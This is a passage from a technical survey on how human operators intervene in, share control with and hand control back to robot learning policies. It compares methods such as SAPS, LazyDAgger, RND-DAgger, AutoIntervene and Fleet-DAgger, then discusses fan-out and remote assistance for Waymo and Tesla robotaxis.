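Xu and colleagues achieve something similar by letting the operator push the robot. The operator holds a handle on the end of the arm, and the controller makes the arm yield like a spring with a stiffness of about 1,000 newtons per metre, so a push of 10 newtons shifts it about one centimetre from the policy's path. The operator can also feel through the handle which way the policy is moving the arm. A sensor records the contact forces, and a key on the handle marks when each correction starts and ends.

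The training method leaves the original policy unchanged and trains a much smaller one on the corrections. The original policy plans about once a second from camera images. The small policy adjusts that plan 50 times a second and also uses the force readings. After 50 episodes with corrections, the success rate rose from 40% to 100% for tipping books upright on a shelf and from 20% to 70% for fitting a belt over two pulleys. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

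To compare this with full takeover, the researchers used the same arm and handle but cleared the policy's queued commands and removed the spring whenever the operator took over. The same kind of small policy, trained on 50 episodes of takeovers, scored 45 percentage points lower on the books and 30 points lower on the belt. It sometimes made large, erratic movements, such as withdrawing its fingers from a book too early. However, the training method may favour the gentler corrections, because the small policy learns the difference between the planned and corrected movements, and a takeover can make that difference large.

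The force readings account for part of the gain, since the best policy without them scored 45 points lower on the book task and 20 points lower on the belt task. When Xu and colleagues updated the small policy after every ten new episodes instead of training it once, the operator had to make larger and larger corrections, and the final policy failed every book trial. They recommend the method only when the original policy succeeds at least 10% to 20% of the time. The operator must also stand within reach of the arm, which rules out remote work.

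### Mixing two commands

The most general way to share control is to average the two commands:

executed command = (1 − a) × policy's command + a × human's command

The weight a is the human's share. At a = 0 the policy has full control, and at a = 1 the human does. A full takeover is therefore a special case, as *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) notes, in which the weight jumps from one extreme to the other. If P is the policy's command and H the human's, the command changes at the takeover by

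(1 − a)P + aH − P = a(H − P)

so an equal mixture halves the jolt.

Averaging can also combine two good decisions into a bad one. Suppose the packing arm is moving forward and an upright flap is in its way. The policy steers left at 10 centimetres per second and the operator steers right at the same speed. With a = 0.5, the sideways speed is

0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 10 = 0

and the arm runs straight into the flap. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) describes this failure as potentially catastrophic and hard to predict, even when nothing else in the scene is moving. With a = 0.8, the arm would move right at 6 centimetres per second, which may or may not be enough to clear the flap. Choosing the weight is usually the hard part, according to *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022), because it depends on the task, the person's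 skill and intentions, and the policy's uncertainty.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, proposed an approach they call policy blending, in which the weight given to the robot's movement depends on how confident the robot is about what the person wants. They also proved that some input from the person will always move the robot, unless the robot always directly opposes the person and the weights make the two movements cancel exactly. The proof concerns only standstills, so it does not rule out a collision in the packing example, where the arm never stops moving forward.

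Dragan and Srinivasa then compared partial and full robot control. Eight students moved their own arms to steer a robot arm towards one of two objects, while software predicted which one they wanted. A "timid" version increased the robot's share of control as the arm approached the predicted object but never gave it full control. An "aggressive" version gave the robot full control once confidence in the prediction passed a threshold. People finished faster with the timid version when the prediction was wrong, but everyone finished faster with the aggressive version when the prediction was right and the object was hard to reach.

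The researchers estimate that aggressive help saves time overall only if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. Some participants preferred the timid version even when it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. The experiment concerns robots that take control from people, but its logic also applies when people intervene. An operator usually intervenes because the policy seems wrong, which is a reason to give the human most of the weight at that moment.

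### SAPS

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, compared an equal mixture, full takeover and a weight based on agreement. If θ is the angle between the human's and the policy's commands, the agreement method sets the human's weight to

a = 1 / (1 + e^(6 cos θ))

The operator's command has a weight of 0.2% when it points the same way as the policy's, 50% when the two are at right angles, and 99.8% when they are opposed. In all three methods, the policy has full control when the operator gives no input.

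The agreement method makes the obstacle problem rarer but does not remove it. If the policy steers 45 degrees to the left of the flap and the operator steers 45 degrees to the right, their commands are at right angles, so the method weights them equally and the arm goes straight toward the flap. If each steers 60 degrees away, the operator's weight rises to 95% and the arm goes right.

Zhou and colleagues ran the pretrained VLA π0.5 on ten simulated tasks, and moved objects or changed instructions so that the policy would often fail. The table gives the averages.

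| Method | Success | Time | Steps with human input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 15.0% | 30.7 s | 0% |
| Equal mixture | 92.6% | 11.1 s | 10.8% |
| Full takeover | 93.2% | 13.2 s | 11.7% |
| Mixing by agreement | 97.4% | 13.0 s | 30.0% |
| Teleoperation throughout | 98.8% | 46.0 s | 100% |

Each of the three ways of intervening rescued most attempts, and the equal mixture did about as well as full takeover. The agreement method's higher success is harder to interpret because the operator used a gamepad with that method and a keyboard with the other two, and gave input in almost three times as many steps. One operator, who had no experience controlling robots, supplied all the human input for these tasks. The paper also reports 25 attempts per task, but success rates such as 34% and 98% would need at least 50.

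Zhou and colleagues tested both kinds of mixing on a real arm with the gamepad, but did not test full takeover. Over three tasks with 20 attempts each, success averaged 98.3% with mixing by agreement and 93.3% with the equal mixture. The equal mixture failed four times, always at closing a drawer, and mixing by agreement failed once, at opening a cabinet. Teleoperation succeeded every time. Mixing was faster than teleoperation on only one task, but it reduced the time operators spent giving input from all of the task to roughly half to two-thirds of it.

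### Training data from shared corrections

Mixing and full takeover leave different recordings for training, even if they finish a task equally well. *Hand-in-the-Loop* started with a policy trained on 20 hours of teleoperation, then trained separate versions of it with one more hour of either teleoperation, full takeovers or copilot corrections. Over three long tasks, such as taking apart an assembly with an electric drill, the versions trained on interventions completed more of the steps than those trained on more teleoperation. The copilot version generally did best. The paper suggests that its data helped because the policy stayed in charge and the recordings remained close to its usual behaviour. Each version was evaluated on only ten rollouts per task.

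Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide a larger comparison in *BlenDAgger*. Their system gives the human's command more weight when it disagrees with the policy's command, when the scene is unfamiliar to the policy or when the operator pushes the controller harder. It calculates separate weights for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation because people rarely control all of these at once. Experienced operators' commands had an average weight of about 0.5 during interventions.

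After five rounds of corrections, policies trained on the mixed commands scooped almonds into a bag in 50% of rollouts, compared with 15% for policies trained on full takeovers with HG-DAgger. For putting a can in a cupboard, the figures were 70% and 40%. Mixing also did better on two of three simulated tasks. On the third, a simple pick-and-place task, both methods levelled off at about 90%. The operators were two of the paper's authors, who necessarily knew which method they were using.

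Mixing reduced the jump in commands at the start and end of interventions by 57%, close to the 50% expected from the formula with a weight of 0.5. Smith and colleagues suggest that smoother transitions and movements closer to the training data may explain the better policies, but did not test the two explanations separately.

A smoother transition can make the robot slower to follow the operator's commands. In one simulated task, Smith and colleagues measured how long the robot's movement took to come within 20% of the operator's command. The median was 0.15 seconds with full takeover, 0.20 seconds with the adaptive weights and 1.15 seconds with a fixed equal mixture. An arm moving at 10 centimetres per second travels 11.5 centimetres in 1.15 seconds, which could matter if a flap is in the way. After three rounds of training, the policy from the fixed mixture still succeeded in 15% of rollouts,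 compared with 5% for full takeover and 27% for the adaptive weights, so the benefit for training doesn't depend entirely on adapting the weight.

Fourteen novices also tried the adaptive weights and full takeover on the two real tasks. With the adaptive weights, they finished faster and intervened for fewer steps, but they did not find the transitions smoother. Their corrections were less useful for training than the experts'. On almond scooping, policies trained on the novices' corrections with adaptive weights improved, while those trained on their full takeovers never completed the task.

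## Giving control back to the policy

Once the operator of the packing arm has lifted the loop of chain off the rim, either the operator or the software has to decide whether the policy can continue. The fault must be fixed, and the policy must also be able to work from the state the operator leaves. The gripper may be at an odd angle, or the operator may have gone on to close the lid, so that the policy has to resume at the flaps.

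The policy may also be working from an outdated plan. Movements queued before the takeover could send the gripper back to where the loop used to be, unless the software clears them, as Gu and colleagues' system does. Some policies also average each new action chunk with earlier ones to smooth the motion, so the software has to discard those earlier chunks.

### A button or an automatic test

In the simplest systems, the operator presses a button or releases a trigger to end the intervention. The operator can see that the chain is in the box but, as *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) points out, has to guess what the robot will do next. The operator may hold on too long and do work the policy could have done, or let go too soon and have to take over again a few seconds later. The PHIL headset reduces the guesswork by displaying the policy's planned path.

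An automatic test for hand-back can use the policy's plans directly, because the policy can keep making predictions while the operator moves the arm. But such a test may return control while the operator is halfway through a movement, or while something it doesn't measure is still wrong.

### Why control can flip back and forth

Suppose a monitor scores how unfamiliar the packing arm's situation is and gives the operator control whenever the score exceeds 0.60. The table uses invented scores to show who has control after each check under three rules.

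| Check | Score | One limit, 0.60 | Call above 0.60, return below 0.40 | Call above 0.60, return after three scores in a row at or below 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Policy | Policy | Policy |
| 2 | 0.64 | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| 3 | 0.57 | Policy | Operator | Operator |
| 4 | 0.63 | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| 5 | 0.58 | Policy | Operator | Operator |
| 6 | 0.62 | Operator | Operator | Operator |
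| 7 | 0.55 | Policy | Operator | Operator |
| 8 | 0.45 | Policy | Operator | Operator |
| 9 | 0.35 | Policy | Policy | Policy |

Control switches between the human and the policy six times with one limit, and twice with either of the other rules. A real robot with one limit may switch even more often, because the policy resumes just inside the limit and its next movement can push the score up again. Engineers call the gap between two limits a hysteresis band. A thermostat uses one to avoid switching the heating on and off every few seconds.

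Both remedies keep the operator in control for longer, in this example for seven checks instead of three. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how disruptive each switch is.

### LazyDAgger

Hoque and colleagues use an earlier version of ThriftyDAgger's burden formula,

B = L · C + D

where C is the number of switches in either direction, D is the number of actions the person performs and L is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. Ten interventions of two actions each cost 20L + 20, while two interventions of ten actions each cost 4L + 20. If the operator has to walk over to the robot and L is 5, the short interventions cost 120 and the long ones 40.

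LazyDAgger modifies SafeDAgger, which uses predicted disagreement both to call the person and to return control. LazyDAgger uses the prediction only for the call. Once the person is acting, the software can measure the difference between the two actions directly:

return control when ‖policy's action − person's action‖ < β_R

The return limit β_R is normally lower than the call limit β_H, which creates a hysteresis band. LazyDAgger adds random noise to the person's actions during training so that the recordings cover more situations.

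In three simulated walking tasks, with programs as supervisors, LazyDAgger switched control 46% to 79% less often than SafeDAgger. Its interventions were longer, so it did not always reduce the total burden. On one task, it saved effort only if a switch took longer than 7.6 actions.

Both methods were also tested on a real robot that had to smooth, align and fold fabric, with ten trials each and no further training. The robot finished 8 trials with LazyDAgger, 2 with SafeDAgger and none without help. Over the ten trials, LazyDAgger needed 21 switches and 43 human actions, and SafeDAgger needed 53 switches and 34 human actions. If a switch takes as long as L actions, the burdens are 21L + 43 and 53L + 34, so LazyDAgger burdens the human less when L is above about 0.28.

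The hysteresis band cannot explain this result because, according to the paper's appendix, the two limits were equal in the fabric tests. Both methods also called for help in the same way, so the likely reason is that LazyDAgger used the person's actual actions to decide when to hand back control. SafeDAgger used predictions, which often ended an intervention before the person had got the fabric past the difficult step.

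### RND-DAgger

Comparing the person's actions with the policy's is a poor way to decide when to hand back control if the two prefer different solutions, because their actions still differ widely when the policy is ready to take over. Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* and base the decision on the robot's situation instead.

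Their method, RND-DAgger, uses two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change. The second learns to reproduce the first one's output, but only on situations in the training data. The novelty score is the squared difference between their outputs:

m(s) = ‖f_fixed(s) − f_learned(s)‖²

The score is low in familiar situations and usually higher in new ones. The expert takes over when the score exceeds a limit, set in these experiments at twice the average score on the training data. The policy gets control back once the score has stayed at or below that limit for W consecutive readings, with W between 5 and 30 depending on the task.

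On a simulated running figure, the expert took over 708 times with a wait of five scores and 1,985 times without one, but the final policies performed about equally well. With a similar wait added to LazyDAgger's two limits, the expert took control once per episode on this task and never gave it back. A low number of switches can mean that the policy hardly ever acts.

Most of these experiments used programs as experts. In a racing game with a human expert, RND-DAgger's policy performed about as well as HG-DAgger's with a similar number of demonstrations. RND-DAgger took less of the expert's time because the game could be sped up while the policy drove, which is not possible with a physical robot.

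Like ensemble disagreement, though, this score measures only familiarity, which doesn't guarantee a good next action.

### AutoIntervene

*AutoIntervene* tests both the situation and the policy's plan. Its software keeps a library of the runs used to train the policy. Each entry contains the camera images at one moment and the 40 actions that followed, about 1.3 seconds of movement. While the operator has control, the policy continues to propose actions in the background, and the software evaluates each proposal in four steps:

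1. It finds the 16 library entries whose images look most like the current ones. All three cameras have to match, so that a good view from one cannot hide a problem in another.
2. Among those entries, it picks the three whose recorded actions are closest to the policy's proposal, using whichever of the robot's two arms matches worse.
3. It calculates how similar the images are and how far the proposed actions are from the recorded ones, averaging the second figure over the last five checks.
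4. It accepts the proposal if both figures are within their limits, and returns control after two acceptances in a row.

The software searches the whole library during an intervention because the operator may have completed part of the task. While the policy has control, the software searches only short stretches of similar runs, and these stretches can only move forward. Otherwise it might match an open box before packing with an open box after packing, even though the two require different actions. The operator takes over after two rejections in a row, or when the search reaches the end of all the stretches, which can happen when the robot keeps missing a grasp.

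Takeover and hand-back have separate limits, calculated as quantiles of the scores on six successful demonstrations that the policy did not train on. A takeover requires an image or action score among the worst 5% of those scores, while a hand-back requires both to be better than the worst 30%. Requiring two acceptances adds little delay because the software checks 30 times a second during an intervention. The stricter hand-back limits and the averaging probably do more than this requirement to prevent control from switching back and forth.

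The researchers tried the method on seven real tasks for a two-armed robot, such as folding a towel and packing it in a box. They started with 30 demonstrations per task and ran two rounds of interventions and retraining. In each round, they kept the interventions from five successful runs per task. They compared the method with a version in which an operator decided both when to take over and when to hand back, and with another that used ten more full demonstrations instead of interventions. The table gives average success over the seven tasks, with 25 unassisted rollouts per task.

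| Training data | Mean success | Additional human control time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 30.9% | None |
| Manual switching, one round | 45.7% | 77.7 s |
| Manual switching, two rounds | 68.6% | 179.9 s |
| AutoIntervene, one round | 59.4% | 66.1 s |
| AutoIntervene, two rounds | 80.0% | 122.9 s |
| Ten more full demonstrations | 56.0% | 465.5 s |

After two rounds, AutoIntervene did better than manual switching on five tasks and worse by a single rollout on the other two. *AutoIntervene* attributes part of the advantage to the hand-back, because an operator who presses the button late adds movements that the policy has already mastered, and these dilute the useful corrections. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it, because the automatic version also changed when takeovers began. A version with manual takeovers and automatic hand-backs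 would separate the two effects.

A smaller experiment tested the switching itself. The robot had to open the lid of a box in ten normal runs and in ten runs after the researchers had moved the box five centimetres. A takeover counted as timely if it came no later than three seconds after the failed grasp. A hand-back counted as correct if the operator had already put the box back and guided the gripper to the lid. The counts below are calculated from the reported rates.

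| Monitor | Timely takeovers in ten disturbed runs | Correct hand-backs after timely takeovers | Normal runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoIntervene | 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| AutoIntervene without the action score | 9 | 5 of 9 | 0 of 10 |
| LazyDAgger | 4 | 0 of 4 | 8 of 10 |
| RND-DAgger, wait of 5 | 8 | 0 of 8 | 9 of 10 |
| RND-DAgger, wait of 30 | 8 | 6 of 8 | 9 of 10 |

LazyDAgger never returned control because the operator's actions stayed too far from the policy's during the repair. RND-DAgger switched control too often, and only 16% of its takeovers in the disturbed runs were justified. That percentage matches 8 out of 50, and each of the ten runs was limited to five cycles of takeover and hand-back, so RND-DAgger probably reached the limit in every run. Removing the action score from AutoIntervene mainly harmed the hand-back, since the scene can look normal again before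 the policy has a suitable plan.

The comparison covers one step of one task, and AutoIntervene itself adapted the rival methods to its robot. It followed the published rules for setting the limits, but RND-DAgger might have done better if tuned for this task. Even ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 75%.

### UniIntervene++

*UniIntervene++* trains a scheduler to learn from experience when to return control to the policy. The scheduler chooses among three controllers: the policy, which is still learning by reinforcement learning; a controller that steers the gripper back towards the path of a successful demonstration; and one that follows a task plan built from simple movements and the estimated positions of the objects. When a controller finishes its turn, the scheduler estimates the value of each available option and picks the one with the highest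 value. It returns control by choosing the policy. Each call to either of the other two controllers incurs a small penalty, as does a long turn by any controller.

A scheduler of this kind could keep choosing the reliable helpers and miss improvements in the policy, so the system periodically runs the policy without assistance. The policy passes this trial if it progresses far enough along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. Several passes in a row lengthen the next trials, and a large deviation or a safety stop shortens them. Where the demonstration barely moves, the trial only checks that the arm stays close to the path.

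On five real tasks, the trained policies succeeded in 89.67% of attempts on average, compared with 83.67% for the two best rival methods. A person had control for 0.77% of the training steps, against 54.03% with HIL-SERL, a method in which a human operator makes the corrections. But the robot still received help for 56.04% of the steps, so the system mostly replaced human help with automated help. While the robot learned to move a ring, the policy's share of control rose from 35.78% to 90.51%, and its success rate without help rose from zero to 88.33%.

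Learned switching did modestly better than choosing controllers at random with fixed probabilities, with 88.33% success against 75% on the ring and 85% against 80% on towel folding. Without the task plan, success was zero on both tasks, so the method depends heavily on having a workable plan for each one. No experiment tested what the unassisted trials contribute.

### Returning to an earlier state

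After a failure, *Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) sends the robot back to an earlier point from which the policy is likely to succeed, and the policy resumes from there. Before the robot starts work, a vision-language model identifies safe moments in the demonstration videos, such as just after a completed grasp. The system stores the policy's internal encoding of the images at those moments as checkpoints. During a run, it tracks the last checkpoint the robot passed and the posture of the arms at that point.

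The monitor compares the policy's new plan with the one from the previous step over the time steps they share, and scores the mean squared difference. If the old plan put the gripper at 2, 3 and 4 centimetres over the next three steps and the new one puts it at 2.1, 3.0 and 4.1, the score is about 0.007. If the chain slips and the new plan is 0, −1 and −2, the score is about 18.7. When the score exceeds a limit taken from successful runs, the arms return to their posture at the checkpoint, the software deletes the old plan and the policy starts again.

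On six real tasks with 20 rollouts each, this raised average success from 66.7% to 80.0%. In a harder test, a person disturbed every run until part of the task visibly failed, for instance by reopening a drawer. Success was 18.3% for the policy alone and 76.7% with the return to a checkpoint. It dropped to 20.8% when Zheng and colleagues kept the same monitor but moved the robot back only until the alarm stopped, and to 67.5% when they used a different monitor with the original checkpoints. The choice of restarting point therefore mattered more than the choice of monitor, and the end of an alarm was a poor sign that the policy was ready.

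The method returns the arms to an earlier posture but leaves the objects where they are. If a disturbance has undone part of the task, the system can pick an earlier checkpoint that looks more like the current scene, but it cannot retrieve an object that has fallen, such as a hammer on the floor. The arms also need a clear path for the direct return, which they had in these tests. Human operators might use the same idea by moving the gripper to a position common in the demonstrations, such as just above the open box, before they give control back.

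### Drivers who mistake the active mode

In cars, hand-back usually requires both that the automation is available and that the driver activates it. The simulated Level 3 car in *Highly automated driving* tells drivers when automation is available, and after a takeover they stay in control until they choose to activate it. The notice serves as the test of whether the automation is competent to drive, and requiring the driver to act is meant to prevent control from changing unnoticed.

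Drivers can still be wrong about who is driving. *Adaptive automation* defines mode confusion as believing that the automation is on when it is off, or the reverse. Drivers may also confuse two automated modes, according to *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023). A driver who mistakes Level 2 for Level 3 may stop watching the road.

*Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience* describes a drive in a Tesla Model X. When the experimenter asked the driver to turn Autopilot back on, the driver was surprised to learn that it was off. A passenger asked whether Autopilot had handled the winding stretch they had just driven, and the driver thought it had not. Earlier studies of Teslas had found the same confusion about whether Autopilot was on, and one attributed it to a lack of noticeable sounds.

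The controls can make errors more likely when a person hands back control. In the simulator described in *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars* (2020), one button on the steering wheel turns the automation both on and off. A driver who presses it to start the automation, not realizing that it is already on, will turn it off. The display has separate symbols for "running", "ready to use", "takeover required" and "disengaged", but they help only if the driver looks at them.

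When a car switches modes by itself, the driver also has to notice the switch. In the *Adaptive automation* experiment, the automation could turn itself on and off while drivers were changing a CD. A bar in the middle of the dashboard showed its status, but the drivers were already looking at the CD, so they had trouble telling whether the car had taken control.

Researchers have tried to detect confusion from behaviour. *Driving Towards Inclusion* (2024) reports that gaze patterns could be used to tell whether older drivers believed they were in automated or manual driving. *Test procedure for the evaluation of partially automated driving HMI* combines observation with questions. If a driver in a Level 2 car lets go of the wheel when the system requires hands on it, the examiner asks why, since the driver may have been careless rather than confused. The examiner counts a misunderstanding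 only if the driver thought letting go was allowed.

Operators of robot arms could make the same mistakes, especially when the software decides the hand-back. They may keep moving a hand controller that no longer does anything because they believe they still have control, or wait for the policy to act when it is waiting for their input. With motorised leader arms like AutoIntervene's, operators can feel the change because the arms start to move with the policy. An ordinary hand controller gives no such cue, so a distinct sound or vibration at each hand-back would probably help.

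## One operator for many robots

An operator who acts only when a robot requests help can serve other robots between requests. The number of robots one operator can serve depends on how often each robot needs help, how long the help takes, and how much harm a robot can do while it waits.

### Neglect time and fan-out

Neglect time is how long a robot can work usefully without a person's attention. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working again, and fan-out is the number of robots one person can serve. The standard formula comes from the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich:

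fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Suppose a packing arm works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help. It takes up one minute of the operator's time in every ten, so the fan-out is 10. Doubling the neglect time to 18 minutes raises the fan-out to 19, and so does halving the interaction time to 30 seconds.

The formula overestimates the fan-out because it assumes that each arm calls just as the operator finishes with the last one. In practice, three arms may call within a minute, and then none may call for a while. The formula also leaves out the time an operator needs to understand a new scene, such as which flaps are still open and where the chain is lying. If that takes 30 seconds, each call takes a minute and a half and the fan-out falls to 7. Even if the repair itself took no time, those 30 seconds would limit the fan-out to 19 unless the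 arms could work alone for longer.

The table shows how long an arm waits, on average, before the operator turns to it. The figures come from a standard queueing model in which working and repair times vary randomly around the averages above.

| Arms per operator | Average wait if switching is instant | Average wait if switching takes 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 seconds | 1 minute 14 seconds |
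| 7 | 58 seconds | 2 minutes 23 seconds |
| 10 | 2 minutes 1 second | 5 minutes 11 seconds |

With ten arms per operator, an arm waits two minutes to get one minute of help, even if the operator switches instantly. That delay might be acceptable in a factory, where a waiting arm only reduces output, but even 31 seconds may be too long for a car stopped in a traffic lane.

### Fleet-DAgger

When several robots are waiting for help, *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses a program to choose which to help first. Many robots run the same policy, and a smaller group of people helps them. A person helps one robot at a time, either by teleoperating it or by doing a "hard reset", such as setting a fallen robot back on its feet. The teleoperated actions train the shared policy, so helping one robot can benefit the whole fleet.

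At every time step, the program scores each robot's need for help. People stay with their current robot until they have finished resetting it or have teleoperated it for a minimum time, and longer if its score is still high. The program sends anyone who is free to the unassisted robot with the highest score. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if people are idle.

The researchers' preferred ranking, C.U.R., gives first priority to robots that have failed and cannot continue. Robots in unfamiliar situations, which the program detects by ensemble disagreement, come next, followed by robots that are likely to fail soon. Early in training, however, the program leaves failed robots where they are. The policy is still so poor that a robot would probably fail again soon after a reset, so people's time is better spent on corrections.

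To compare rankings, Hoque and colleagues proposed a measure called return on human effort:

return on human effort = (M / N) × total reward / (1 + total helping time)

N is the number of robots and M is the number of people. The reward is 1 for each completed task, and in the experiments, helping time is in hundreds of time steps. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when nobody helps. If 100 robots complete 2,000 tasks with 50,000 steps of help from ten people, the return is 0.1 × 2,000 / (500 + 1), or about 0.4.

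The measure counts the time people spend helping but not the time they spend waiting to be called. If 20 people shared the same 50,000 steps of help, the return would double to 0.8, although the employer would be paying twice as many people for the same output. The measure is therefore a fair way to compare rankings for a given team, but a poor guide to how large the team should be.

The main experiments used 100 simulated robots, with ten trained programs in place of people. The tasks were walking on two legs, walking on four legs and manipulating a cube with a robot hand. In all three, robots completed more tasks under C.U.R. than under the other rankings, and the return on human effort was up to 8.8 times as high. The robots also needed fewer hard resets on the walking tasks but more on the hand task. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the hand task was too hard for the policy to learn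 in the available time, so the hand often dropped the cube again after a reset.

C.U.R. had only a small lead in a test with four real arms and two people. The arms pushed a cube to a target, and the people could choose between equally good pushes. A policy trained on such choices can appear uncertain when it needs no help, so uncertainty is a less useful signal when the helpers are people rather than programs. The method also assumes that people understand every robot's situation perfectly and switch between robots without delay, so the experiments don't show how much of the benefit would be lost to switching.

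### Later ways of sharing attention

Fleet-DAgger treats all helpers as equally skilled. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) instead assigns each failure to an operator based on what the failure requires and on each operator's abilities, past performance, and workload, including their other work. The operators may be remote or beside the robot.

Other researchers have used mathematical tools from scheduling. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes work by Dahiya and colleagues that treats choosing which robot to help as a "restless bandit" problem, in which each robot's situation keeps changing whether or not anyone attends to it. Under certain conditions, the program can calculate an index of how valuable it is to help each robot now, and the operator goes to the robot with the highest index. In a method by Costen and colleagues, robots bid for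 help, and the bids also reflect how much the system would learn about the operator's performance.

*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the supervision of twelve real robots between two people. A floor operator walks among the robots, triggers takeovers and resets the objects. A teleoperator stays at a virtual-reality station and performs the corrections. This division reduces switching between kinds of work, and only the teleoperator needs extensive training in teleoperation. However, the teleoperator still has to understand a new scene at each takeover. A learned model can also request takeovers.

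After training, the policies succeeded in 80% to 95% of attempts on four tasks and completed tasks 1.7 to 4.2 times as fast as the policy they started from. These gains come from the whole training process, including software that selects useful parts of the recordings, so they do not measure how much the division of labour contributed.

### Waymo's 70 assistants

Robotaxi companies have far more vehicles per remote worker than these laboratories have robots per operator. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how people remotely assist their driverless vehicles. Waymo replied that it has over 3,000 robotaxis and about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time, half in the United States and half in the Philippines. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only give information or advice.

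The figure of 70 is therefore the number of assistants on duty at once, as Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) also makes clear. If each assistant works 40 hours a week, covering 70 positions around the clock takes about 300 people. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the assistants as "overseeing" the robotaxis, but Waymo says they do not monitor vehicles continuously. They answer a request, usually within seconds, and return to a pool to wait for the next one.

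Dividing 3,000 by 70 gives about 43 vehicles per assistant, but the 3,000 includes vehicles that are parked or charging. Waymo's weekly totals of 4 million miles and 400,000 rides give a better idea of the workload, which is about 340 miles and 34 rides per hour for each assistant on duty.

A hypothetical example shows what such a team could handle. Suppose each request takes an assistant 60 seconds and the assistants are busy half the time. Each then answers 30 requests an hour, and together they answer

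70 × 30 = 2,100 requests an hour

With 3,000 active vehicles, that allows 0.7 requests per vehicle-hour, or one every 86 minutes. The fan-out formula gives 86 such vehicles for an assistant who never pauses and 43 for one who is busy half the time. But not all 3,000 vehicles are on the road at once. Waymo's weekly mileage implies about 1,600 at a time, assuming an average of 15 miles per hour, so the same team could answer 1.3 requests per vehicle-hour.

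The actual number of requests is unknown, because all seven companies withheld it. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant answers. An assistant may therefore spend much less than 60 seconds on an average request.

The ratio may also have changed since February. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reported in December that Waymo had added 771 vehicles in Texas in six months. Tesla's registered autonomous vehicles there rose from 42 in May to more than 1,500 in November.

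### Remote advice and remote driving

A Waymo car that meets an unusual obstacle can request a suggested path around it from an assistant. The car's software stays in control throughout, continues to make decisions while it waits, and can delay or reject the suggestion, for instance if a cyclist is about to enter the proposed path. Other requests are simpler, such as checking whether the car is clean. Specially trained Waymo staff can also use a tool to move a stopped car off a high-speed road at 2 mph, but Waymo said in February that it had used the tool only in training.

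Tesla's assistants also give advice, suggest new paths and order short, slow movements forwards or backwards. They can drive the car remotely too, which Tesla describes in its letter as a last resort for "rare cases". An assistant can take control only at 2 mph or less and cannot exceed 10 mph. The other six companies said their staff do not drive the vehicles remotely.

Delay is the main argument against remote driving. The picture takes time to reach the assistant, and the command takes time to travel back. With 150 milliseconds each way, a car at 10 mph moves 1.3 metres before it responds to what the camera recorded, even if the assistant reacts instantly. At 30 mph it moves four metres. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla gave the senator no delay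 figures.

Waymo reported median one-way delays of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. Markey's office considers the longer delay a safety risk. The extra tenth of a second matters much less when an operator advises the car than when the operator drives it, because an exchange of advice already takes seconds. A street can change in that time, so the car has to check that a suggested path is still clear before following it.

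Remote drivers also see only what the cameras show and cannot feel the car move, which makes narrow spaces difficult, as Playtech.ro's *Cinci accidente Tesla Robotaxi ridică întrebări despre cine conduce* points out. A car is likely to get stuck and need help in those spaces.

UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, relaying an analysis by the car news site Electrek, describes collisions that fit this explanation. In August 2026, a remote operator in Dallas drove a robotaxi between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV and hit the SUV at about 0.4 mph. At that speed a car moves only five centimetres in 300 milliseconds, so a poor view seems a more likely cause than delay. Another operator hit a dumpster in an Austin alley at about 1 mph. In earlier cases, operators hit a metal fence at 8 mph, a construction barrier at 9 mph and a tree stump. Tesla had reported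 36 robotaxi incidents, including these five. It does not publish the number of remote interventions, so these reports cannot be used to calculate a crash rate.

Remote assistants can also give wrong advice. According to Markey's office, the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. All seven companies had said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. A car can use its own sensors to check whether a suggested path is clear, but when it requests help with something it cannot interpret, it may have no good reason to reject a wrong answer.

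The main argument for remote driving is that, without it, a car that cannot follow advice may block the road until someone arrives. Tesla says its system can move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a first responder or field worker. Motional, which only gives advice, leaves the vehicle stopped and may send staff if it cannot solve the problem remotely. Waymo's unused 2 mph tool suggests that the company also sees some need to move stranded cars.

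Neither design can free every car. Tu.no's *«Selvkjørende» biler styres fra andre land* (2026) reports that several Waymo cars ran out of battery while stuck in heavy traffic during San Francisco's 4 July celebrations in 2026 and had to be towed. A remote driver could hardly have moved them through the jam.

Remote driving probably also lowers the fan-out, because the operator has to attend to one car for the whole manoeuvre, whereas giving advice may take only seconds. It seems a reasonable last resort for clearing a lane at very low speed when the operator can see all around the car. The Dallas and Austin collisions suggest that low speed alone does not make it safe.

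### When many vehicles call at once

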